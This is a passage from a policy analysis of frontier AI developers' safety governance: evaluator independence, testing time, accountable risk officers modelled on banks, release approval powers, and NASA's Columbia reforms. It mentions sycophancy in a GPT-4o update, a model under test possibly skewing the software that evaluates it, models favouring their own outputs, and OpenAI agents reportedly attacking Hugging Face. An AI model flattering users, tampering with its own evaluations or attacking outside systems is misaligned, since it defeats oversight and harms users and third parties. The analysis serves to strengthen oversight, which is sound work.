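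Fear of dismissal can influence people who are never dismissed. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. Evaluators who are unsure of the rules may avoid outside experts or soften a criticism, even if no manager asks them to. Written rules would help, as would requiring someone outside the evaluator's management to review any dismissal.

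### Shorter tests and earlier versions

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published by the Financial Times in April 2025, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups recently had only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months in, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them.

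OpenAI said that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. If software can run in an afternoon what once took a team a month, a shorter schedule need not mean a weaker test. But automation does not help much with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, because people find those by trying things out and following up surprises.

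Setting a launch date before safety testing begins is a clearer warning sign than a short testing schedule. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before safety testing began, and that the team then had about a week to test it. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Evaluators in that position can still object, but everyone knows that an objection means postponing a planned launch.

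Time pressure has probably grown since. When OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026, Chen said the company was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". He gave this as a reason for the reorganisation, saying it made safety work harder to coordinate.

Lack of time can also reduce access. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model and not on the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical, which may well have been true, but whoever judges that also decides whether the test results apply to the released model. An independent team would make that judgement itself, and would have the right to repeat its tests if it disagreed with the developer.

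### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of a mistake in April 2025 shows what can happen when testers are free to object but have no numbers to support their objections. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

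OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of being accurate or helpful. Before launch, the update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial that compared a small group of its users' reactions with those of people using the old version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so they had no measurements to support their impression. The company launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

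The trial figures had the same weakness as the model, because both were shaped by what users liked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. People often like flattery, so a model that had learned to flatter them would do well in a trial that measured whether they were pleased.

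This was not a catastrophic risk, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone punished the testers or hid their concerns. Their independence allowed them to give the decision-makers an accurate warning, but not to make the company act on it. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement. That change matters for catastrophic risk too, since the first sign of a new danger may well be an expert's sense that something is wrong.

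### David Robinson's resignation

Control over the wording of a final report depends heavily on who writes it. David Robinson led the writing of these reports at OpenAI for 12 launches. He resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also called the company's culture broken in an interview with Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

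Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson's essay as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". This approach works when mistakes are small enough to fix afterwards, as they were with GPT-4o. Robinson argued that it would fail with AI agents that act on their own, and asked readers to imagine such agents locking up hospitals as ransomware gangs do. He argued that developers should instead work like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error and slow, careful planning before each release.

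OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Its recent conduct partly supports this. The News International reported that, in the preceding weeks, the company had cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models.

Robinson was unusually well placed to see how evaluations became public reports, though one former employee's view cannot establish what a whole company is like. His complaint also casts doubt on securing independence with a checklist, because he thought that rules and new laws would not be enough. A company could give its evaluators a good reporting line, fair pay and final say over their reports, and still release models so often that nobody has time to think.

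### When AI models do the evaluating

Evaluators have responded to short schedules partly by letting AI models do more of the testing. A model can invent test scenarios, play a user, read thousands of records, grade the results and draft the findings. Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, works roughly this way, with one model talking to the model under test and another scoring the transcripts.

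The people who designed these teams assumed that a second group would notice different things from the first. That may no longer hold if both rely on the same AI model. Suppose a careful team mistakenly clears 10 of every 100 dangerous models. If two such teams make unrelated mistakes, only about 1 of the 100 will get past both. Now suppose both teams use the same AI model to read the test records, and 8 of each team's 10 mistakes come from something this model overlooks. About 8 dangerous models will then get past both teams. The company gets little from the second team in this case, even though the two teams are separate on its organisation chart and have different bosses.

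Using a different AI model for the second review should help, but perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study used ordinary test questions, so the 60 per cent figure may not carry over to safety reviews.

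The model under test is the worst choice of reviewer. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to rate their own writing above other text that people considered equally good. A model with aims of its own might also hide evidence on purpose. Anthropic already disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) that staff working under time pressure had used the model to fix the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the systems meant to measure it.

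Separation of duties has to cover the tools as well as the people. At a minimum, a model should never provide the only analysis of its own safety. The second team should start from the original test records instead of the first team's AI-written summary, and should use a different model where it can. Some of its members should read a random sample of the records themselves before seeing any model's analysis of them, because people probably make different mistakes than models do.

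Evaluators also need control over the AI tools they use. If the research division trains the reviewing model, writes its instructions and can replace it at will, the evaluators depend on the people whose work they are checking. They could stay on one version of the model, keep its instructions private and record any change. An older model they have studied for longer would be easier to trust, but it might miss tricks that a newer model could carry out. Reviewing by hand avoids relying on a model, but it is slow, and a team with a few days before launch will be tempted to drop it first.

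A company can measure how independent its two evaluation teams are by planting known problems in a set of test records and giving both teams the same set. If the teams miss different problems, the second review is catching some that the first missed. If they miss the same ones, the company in effect has only one evaluator, and it should change the second team's tools before relying on that team's approval.

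## The executive who answers for catastrophic risk

Even an excellent evaluation team can report a danger to a company where nobody is responsible for acting on it. One remedy is an accountable executive, a named senior person responsible for how the company manages catastrophic risk. This person must explain that management to someone who is entitled to ask and who can impose a consequence if the explanation is poor.

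When OpenAI prepares a release, staff run the tests, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. An executive accountable for catastrophic risk may do none of these things, but must explain why the company relied on the tests if they missed something obvious. If the accountable executive warns against a release and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the accountable executive answers for the quality of the warning and the chief executive answers for ignoring it.

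The executive also needs enough power to prevent a failure. An executive who cannot get processors for tests, delay a launch or speak to the board will be blamed for failures they had no chance to prevent.

### The bank chief risk officer

Banks have had such a post for decades, and American rules now describe it in detail. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) requires bank groups with at least $100 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer who has managed risk at large, complex financial firms. The officer oversees the group's overall risk limits, checks that the group stays within them and tests its controls. The officer must also report weaknesses and new dangers to the board's risk committee, and is responsible for resolving the weaknesses promptly.

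The officer reports directly to the chief executive and the risk committee. Reporting to the chief executive gives the officer a part in everyday decisions, and reporting to the committee lets the officer take bad news to the board without going through the chief executive. The committee must receive the officer's reports at least every quarter, so speaking to directors is routine and need not look disloyal. The committee's chair cannot have worked for the bank in the previous three years or be a close relative of a recent executive.

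The Federal Reserve requires the officer's pay and other incentives to be "consistent with providing an objective assessment of the risks" that the bank takes. It gives no formula, but a bonus based on trading profits would be hard to defend. The large shareholdings that AI developers commonly give their senior staff would probably be hard to defend too.

A rule requiring the post cannot guarantee that it stays filled. Silicon Valley Bank went about eight months in 2022 without a chief risk officer and failed the following March. The vacancy was probably not the main cause, because the bank had bought most of the bonds that ruined it before the officer left. But for much of the time when the bank could still have changed course, it had no chief risk officer to press it to do so.

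### Personal responsibility in Britain

In Britain, senior bankers answer to regulators as well as to their employers. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016.

A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start work. The bank submits a statement of what that person is responsible for, along with a map showing how all its senior managers' responsibilities fit together, so that any gaps are visible. If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who took those steps therefore has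 a defence even if the outcome was terrible.

The regime has produced few penalties. One followed a botched computer upgrade at TSB in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to ensure TSB had properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

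In the authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of surveyed firms said the regime had improved behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, so the figure is weak evidence that banks became safer. The statements and maps are still worth copying, and an AI developer could write them without waiting for a law.

### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank groups, which held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each group every year on the strength and independence of its risk management, using six measures:

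- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The paper combined these measures into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that set the weights according to how the measures varied together. It then compared the index with each bank's tail risk, meaning its exposure to rare, severe losses. It measured tail risk as the average fall in the bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or roughly 12 days. The typical fall was 4.7 per cent.

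Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better returns for shareholders. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next, even when each bank was compared only with itself at other times.

All of the banks had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40 per cent in 1994, so merely having one cannot explain much of the difference between banks during the crisis. The officers' standing varied far more. Even in 2009, fewer than half of the banks counted theirs among their five best-paid executives.

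It is harder to say whether strong risk management caused the lower risk. A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous loans and appoint a powerful risk officer, in which case its caution, and not the officer, could explain the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it any more than other banks did.

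Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but a bank's leaders might respond to a recent scare by both cutting risks and promoting the risk officer. The researchers ran further tests and concluded that this could not explain the whole result, but acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate. The index also combines the officer's status with the quality of the board committee, so the study cannot isolate the officer's contribution.

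The index also does not record whom the officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid studied this reporting line at banks in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and profitability during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This supports having the officer report to the board, though cautious banks may also be more likely to choose that arrangement.

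### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Among AI developers, Anthropic has come closest to creating such a post. Its policy gives the RSO six duties.

| Duty | What it makes the RSO |
|---|---|
| Propose changes to the policy | An author of the rules |
| Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on risk assessments | A decision-maker |
| Review major contracts for consistency with the policy | A checker |
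| Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources | A manager |
| Receive and deal with reports of possible breaches | An investigator |
| Make judgement calls on what the policy means | An interpreter of the rules |

The duty to oversee resources is valuable because it makes one person responsible for noticing if a safety team never receives the computing power it needs. The RSO can also declare that the public version of a Risk Report is heavily redacted, which can trigger an outside review.

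Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has many duties, and some of them involve checking their own work. The officer helps write the rules, decides what they mean, approves models under them and hears complaints that somebody has broken them. To limit this, the chief executive must also approve releases, the board approves changes to the policy, staff can take complaints to someone else, and a third party reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year.

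Both known holders of Anthropic's responsible scaling officer (RSO) post have been co-founders with another senior job. Sam McCandlish was also chief technology officer. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over, and AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported that Anthropic was also recruiting a head of responsible scaling. A full-time deputy like this can do most of the daily work, but the RSO is still accountable for it.

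In the Three Lines Model, chief scientists and chief technology officers lead the first line, which creates the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli counted someone as a chief risk officer only if their only job was managing risk across the whole bank, so neither McCandlish nor Kaplan would have qualified.

The governance section of Anthropic's policy does not specify who the RSO reports to, and it does not guarantee the RSO a direct line to the board or the LTBT. According to The Information's organisation chart of Anthropic (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a director in May 2026, but Kaplan was not. As a co-founder, Kaplan can presumably reach the directors whenever necessary, but an RSO hired from outside might need a written guarantee of access.

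### The nearest posts at other developers

The head of preparedness role at OpenAI resembled that of a chief risk officer for catastrophic harm, but nobody held it for long. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was in the role until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

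Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and left the post about eight months later to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change when it happened. It told Obsolete that it had brought all safety governance under the SAG, whose leaders would serve one-year terms to give the group both continuity and fresh perspectives. Rotation has those benefits, but if a decision goes wrong two years later, the person who has to deal with the consequences may have had no part in it.

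In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, at a salary of $550,000 according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025). The job included leading the technical strategy and execution of the company's safety framework, according to Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI’s ‘head of preparedness’ role to tackle AI risks* (2026). Dylan Scandinaro started in February 2026 and moved to other work after about five months. OpenAI named no successor, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety, now oversees the preparedness work. The company did not disclose this until August, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

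Other developers have mostly relied on committees or unnamed officials. In 2025 Google DeepMind described one body, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that recommended safety measures for very advanced AI, and another that reviewed projects against the company's principles. Despite Legg's seniority, leading an advisory group does not make him answerable for a release.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision on a high-risk model to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates. Meta's framework of the same year refers only to senior decision-makers. Both companies may know whom they mean, but outsiders would struggle to work out whom to question after an accident.

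xAI, now part of SpaceX, chose to divide the responsibility. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) provides for a separate "risk owner" for each kind of danger, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. Each owner can become an expert, but somebody also has to answer for dangers that cross the boundaries, such as an AI agent that escapes control by hacking.

### Executives with two jobs, or an insecure one

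An accountable executive who also leads research learns of problems early, understands the technology and can order a change without asking another department. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings instead of acting on them. Mia Glaese holds both responsibilities at OpenAI, and Kaplan's two roles at Anthropic are similar.

A research leader who also answers for safety faces a conflict when both jobs need the same resources. Suppose that evaluators ask for another two weeks and a thousand processors, but the next training run needs those processors on Monday. The leader has to choose between their own two responsibilities. They may honestly conclude that the extra tests would add little, and nobody of equal rank is responsible for challenging that conclusion.

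American standards for large national banks (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) bar executives of the units that take risks from overseeing independent risk management. An AI developer might reasonably make its head of research responsible for building models safely, but it should then make someone else responsible for judging whether they are safe.

An executive is in a weaker position than their title suggests if the chief executive can dismiss them without anyone else's approval. Paul Moore, former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told Parliament in 2009 that he had lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. He said the chief executive, James Crosby, had personally made the decision. Crosby denied that the warnings were the reason, and an investigation that HBOS commissioned from the accountants KPMG sided with the bank. HBOS came close to collapse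 in 2008. Whatever the reason for Moore's dismissal, it is unlikely to have encouraged other risk managers to speak up.

The Federal Reserve's double reporting line does not fully solve this, because the rule does not specify who may remove the officer. The standards for national banks require the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive. AI developers could easily copy this protection. A chief executive could still make the job unpleasant or move the work elsewhere, so the board should also have to approve any major cut in the risk executive's duties.

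In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely through a special share. Kaplan, a co-founder, could lose the RSO title but would remain one of the seven people behind that share. This makes him harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but also harder to hold to account, and it gives him a large personal interest in Anthropic's success.

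The chief executive could also take on the role. OpenAI only partly does this. Jain oversees the researchers who assess each type of danger, while Altman or a delegate decides on releases. A chief executive has all the authority the job needs and could not credibly claim to have been overruled by a subordinate. But they would have little time for it, and the board would hear about danger from the same person who reports on revenue. The directors also could not replace the risk officer without replacing the chief executive.

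Banks under the British regime avoid this choice because the chief executive and the chief risk officer each have their own statement of responsibilities. The chief executive can answer for running the business, and the chief risk officer for assessing its risks.

### Scapegoats and bystanders

When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, The Verge ran O'Brien's *Sam Altman is hiring someone to worry about the dangers of AI* with a picture captioned "ISO [in search of] corporate scapegoat". The joke describes a real danger, which is that a company can give someone an impressive title and little power, then dismiss them after a disaster and change nothing else. As an alternative to their own theory, Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously the similar possibility that banks might appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors while traders and other executives kept control.

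The TSB case shows how hard it can be to tell a scapegoat from a culprit. Abarca was the only executive the regulators fined, although the whole leadership had been involved in the upgrade. But they identified a specific step that he was responsible for taking and had not taken. A test of reasonable steps protects an officer much better than a general feeling that somebody should go, especially if the officer has kept a record of requests that colleagues refused.

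Naming one officer to answer for risk may also make everyone else less careful. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found evidence of this at American banks, which increased their holdings of new and riskier derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to pay. One of the study's explanations is that managers watched their own behaviour less closely once an expert was there to do it for them. Another is that the new officers encouraged the trades because they saw their job as earning the best return for a given amount of risk.

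This is the most serious evidence against the post, though it does not directly contradict the findings on tail risk. Pernell and her colleagues studied what happened when banks appointed a risk officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's index depends heavily on how much standing the officer had. A weak officer might reassure colleagues without restraining them. Banks planning to buy more derivatives may also have appointed risk officers in preparation, which would produce the same pattern.

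A developer can reduce the danger by giving its other executives written responsibilities too. The head of research would answer for what happens during training, the head of product for the safeguards that customers use, and the head of security for protecting the model from theft. The accountable executive would answer for whether the company had combined these pieces into an honest assessment of the overall risk. After a serious incident, the board could then question each executive about their own part instead of questioning only one.

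## Who can stop a release

An accountable executive who thinks a model is too dangerous to launch may have the power to block the launch, or only to object to it. Companies tend to leave this unclear by using words such as "oversight" and "sign-off", which can describe any of four powers.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion that the decision-maker may reject | The launch goes ahead if the decision-maker wants it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) |
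| Approve | Give or withhold consent that the launch needs | The launch waits | A drug manufacturer's quality control unit |
| Veto | Forbid a launch that would otherwise happen | The launch goes ahead | OpenAI's board, when it reverses a decision |
| Halt | Stop work already under way, before anyone knows whether the worry is justified | The work continues | The OpenAI staff whom automated monitors page |

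The power to approve a launch and the power to veto it can both stop it, but they have different effects when the holder is busy or unsure. If the holder has not finished reading the test results, a launch that needs approval waits, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. A company that wants to wait when the evidence is incomplete should therefore require approval.

Someone must be able to halt a training run without waiting for a meeting, because an AI agent that attacks another company's computers during training may do its damage within hours. That person has to be on duty and will often be fairly junior. They need less evidence than a veto holder does, because someone senior can restart the work the next morning. The authority to stop a training run does not include a say over the launch.

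### Overruling an adviser

If a chief executive goes ahead with a launch against a safety group's advice and nobody has to record it, the chief executive faces no consequences. The directors do not know that there was a disagreement, and the group learns that objecting is a waste of effort.

A rule could require the chief executive to send the board the group's advice and written reasons for launching before the launch. The group still could not stop the release, but the directors could, and they would know that they might need to. Investigators could also read the written reasons after an accident, which should discourage the chief executive from relying on the weakest arguments.

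Keeping a record of advisers' warnings may lead them to warn about everything, because a warning on file protects them if something goes wrong and does them little harm if nothing does. A chief executive who gets a warning with every model will discount every warning. Asking the group for a plain recommendation for or against release would help, because advisers find it harder to hedge a yes or a no.

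### OpenAI's chain

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only advise. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the group's members and chair, and the chair makes any decision required of the group. The leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it.

OpenAI promises to document the conclusions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead. An employee could therefore notice that the company had rejected the SAG's recommendation. But the framework does not require the leadership to explain a rejection to the SAG or report it to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

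The SSC can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In September 2024 OpenAI also said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. The directors can use these powers to block a release only if they hear about a problem in time. OpenAI could address this by adding a sentence to the framework that requires anyone who rejects a SAG recommendation to send the SSC the recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it before launch.

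OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 adds a role for the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of its models in the European Union. These directors oversee the most serious risks there, while OpenAI OpCo, the American operating company, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI does not explain in the framework whether these directors could keep a model out of Europe once the chief executive had approved it, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of release decisions.

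The newer document also bars the company from releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Staff must write down why the risk is acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations, and describe foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might fail. This record is useful, but the chief executive or a delegate still decides whether a model's remaining risk is too high for release.

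### Anthropic's chain

At Anthropic, staff comment on the draft Risk Report before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives these two together "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, so the RSO appears to hold a real power of approval. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

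The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback only after the decision is made. Directors can then read the criticisms that the chief executive and the RSO set aside. Apart from the timing, this comes close to recorded overruling. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted final report.

Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already impose most of it. Requiring the extra approval is sensible because every company in a race can make the same argument about the others.

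OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework does not require the board to approve the change.

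### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers disclose less about who holds which powers. Google's February 2025 framework named three internal councils that might approve the response to a dangerous capability, but the current version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". At Microsoft, staff send the responsible executives a recommendation arguing that a model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk.

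Meta's 2025 framework barred the company from releasing a model it rated high-risk and required it to stop developing one it rated critical. A leadership team applied these rules, so in practice its members would have had the power to approve or halt work on a model. xAI's 2025 framework allowed a temporary shutdown of a system if keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, but did not identify who would order the shutdown.

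| Developer | Assesses | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule | Is merely told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluation staff, then the SAG | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Board; the SSC can delay a release | Employees, if they ask |
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Internal reviewers comment | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and LTBT if rivals' risks are central | No special procedure | Board and LTBT in other cases; employees |
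| Google DeepMind | Evaluators outside the model's development team | A safety council, as described in 2025 | "Appropriate governance function" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Not specified | Leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft (2025) | Evaluation staff | Staff, in a written case | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Not specified | Not specified |
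| xAI (2025) | A "risk owner" for each danger | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

A board could also replace the chief executive, but that is a slow and drastic way to stop one model, and directors would rarely use it for a borderline test result.

### A biological threshold two weeks before launch

A hypothetical case shows how the two best-documented chains, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, would work under pressure. Suppose a launch is two weeks away when tests suggest the new model could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. The finding would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It would also meet Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if the model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise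 need to recruit.

At OpenAI, staff would put the result in the Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG. The group could accept that the model had crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as a laboratory study, which might well take longer than two weeks. It would not have to wait for proof, since OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. OpenAI also has a fast track for urgent risks.

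Once the company accepted the Critical rating, the framework would require it to halt further development. The SAG would advise on whether the proposed safeguards were good enough, and the chief executive would decide. If the chief executive rejected the advice and kept the release date, the SSC could still intervene. But no rule would guarantee that its members knew about the disagreement, so intervention would depend largely on someone telling a director.

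At Anthropic, the same finding would not trigger a halt. At this threshold, the company plans to extend its existing protections, including filters on dangerous requests and controls against model theft, to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them early. Its policy includes a stricter standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get reliable help from the model. Anthropic recommends that standard for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following it alone.

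Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive would both have to agree to the launch. The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the launch might fall between two reports. If the model was significantly more capable than those Anthropic had already analysed, the company would have to publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. It is less clear whether the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve a launch between reports if its justification relied on rivals' risks, because the policy ties their approval to the Risk Report. The Trust could ask for an outside review of the report, but reviewers have 30 days to comment and the launch is 14 days away.

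OpenAI therefore has the stricter rule, while Anthropic requires more people to agree. Neither process would reliably stop a release if the top executives were determined to keep to the planned date. One such executive could be enough at OpenAI, and it would take two at Anthropic.

### The pause of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, straight after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed this again fairly quickly in a more limited form, then examined each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems.

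The first step was clearly a halt. The hold on the largest run is harder to classify, because OpenAI called the run "planned" on 18 August but said on 1 September that it had "restarted" it. If the run had not begun, the company had withheld approval, which is usually easier than abandoning work it has already paid for.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable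 models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

The pause is good evidence that a frontier developer can interrupt its most valuable work while competitors carry on. How the decision was made is unclear, because OpenAI did not say in its announcements of 7 August and 18 August who ordered the pause, whether the SAG had recommended it or whether the SSC reviewed it. Since a chief executive can stop work without a safety group's permission, the formal powers matter when the chief executive wants to continue, and nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that its chief executive wanted to continue in August.

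Critics also asked who decides when a halt is over. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* called the framework's condition for resuming "completely circular", because the company may resume once it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and it has never published that standard. The rule is not strictly circular, since a company could write the standard first and then measure itself against it. But if the company writes the standard in private while it is eager to resume, outsiders cannot tell whether it lowered the standard to fit its safeguards. The post rightly proposes publishing the criteria before the decision, which would require little of OpenAI.

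OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (published on 28 September), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run would then need approval to continue, so stopping it would not depend on someone being willing to halt it. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still writing the framework. In November it also introduced Control Room, which its safety news page describes as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

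### Releasing a model rated Critical

The Critical rating delayed Astra's release to customers and changed its terms, but did not prevent it. The framework allows the company to release a Critical model once its leadership judges the safeguards sufficient. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards met this test, again without naming who had decided.

OpenAI chose to release GPT-6 Astra in stages. Selected organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

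Releasing a model in stages gives safety staff more than one chance to stop it, if each stage needs fresh approval. It also makes refusing easier, since an adviser can propose a smaller launch instead of none. The SAG can recommend different release conditions for this purpose. A few days between stages is long enough to catch an obvious fault but probably too short to detect a patient attacker.

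### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

NASA has spent two decades trying to give engineers a power that managers cannot quietly ignore. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after insulating foam struck its left wing during launch. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the craft, but foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it.

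In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule, and it could also waive its own technical requirements. It had granted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of these had not been reviewed in ten years. Safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding.

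The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. The authority would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would need approval from someone with nothing to gain from the flight.

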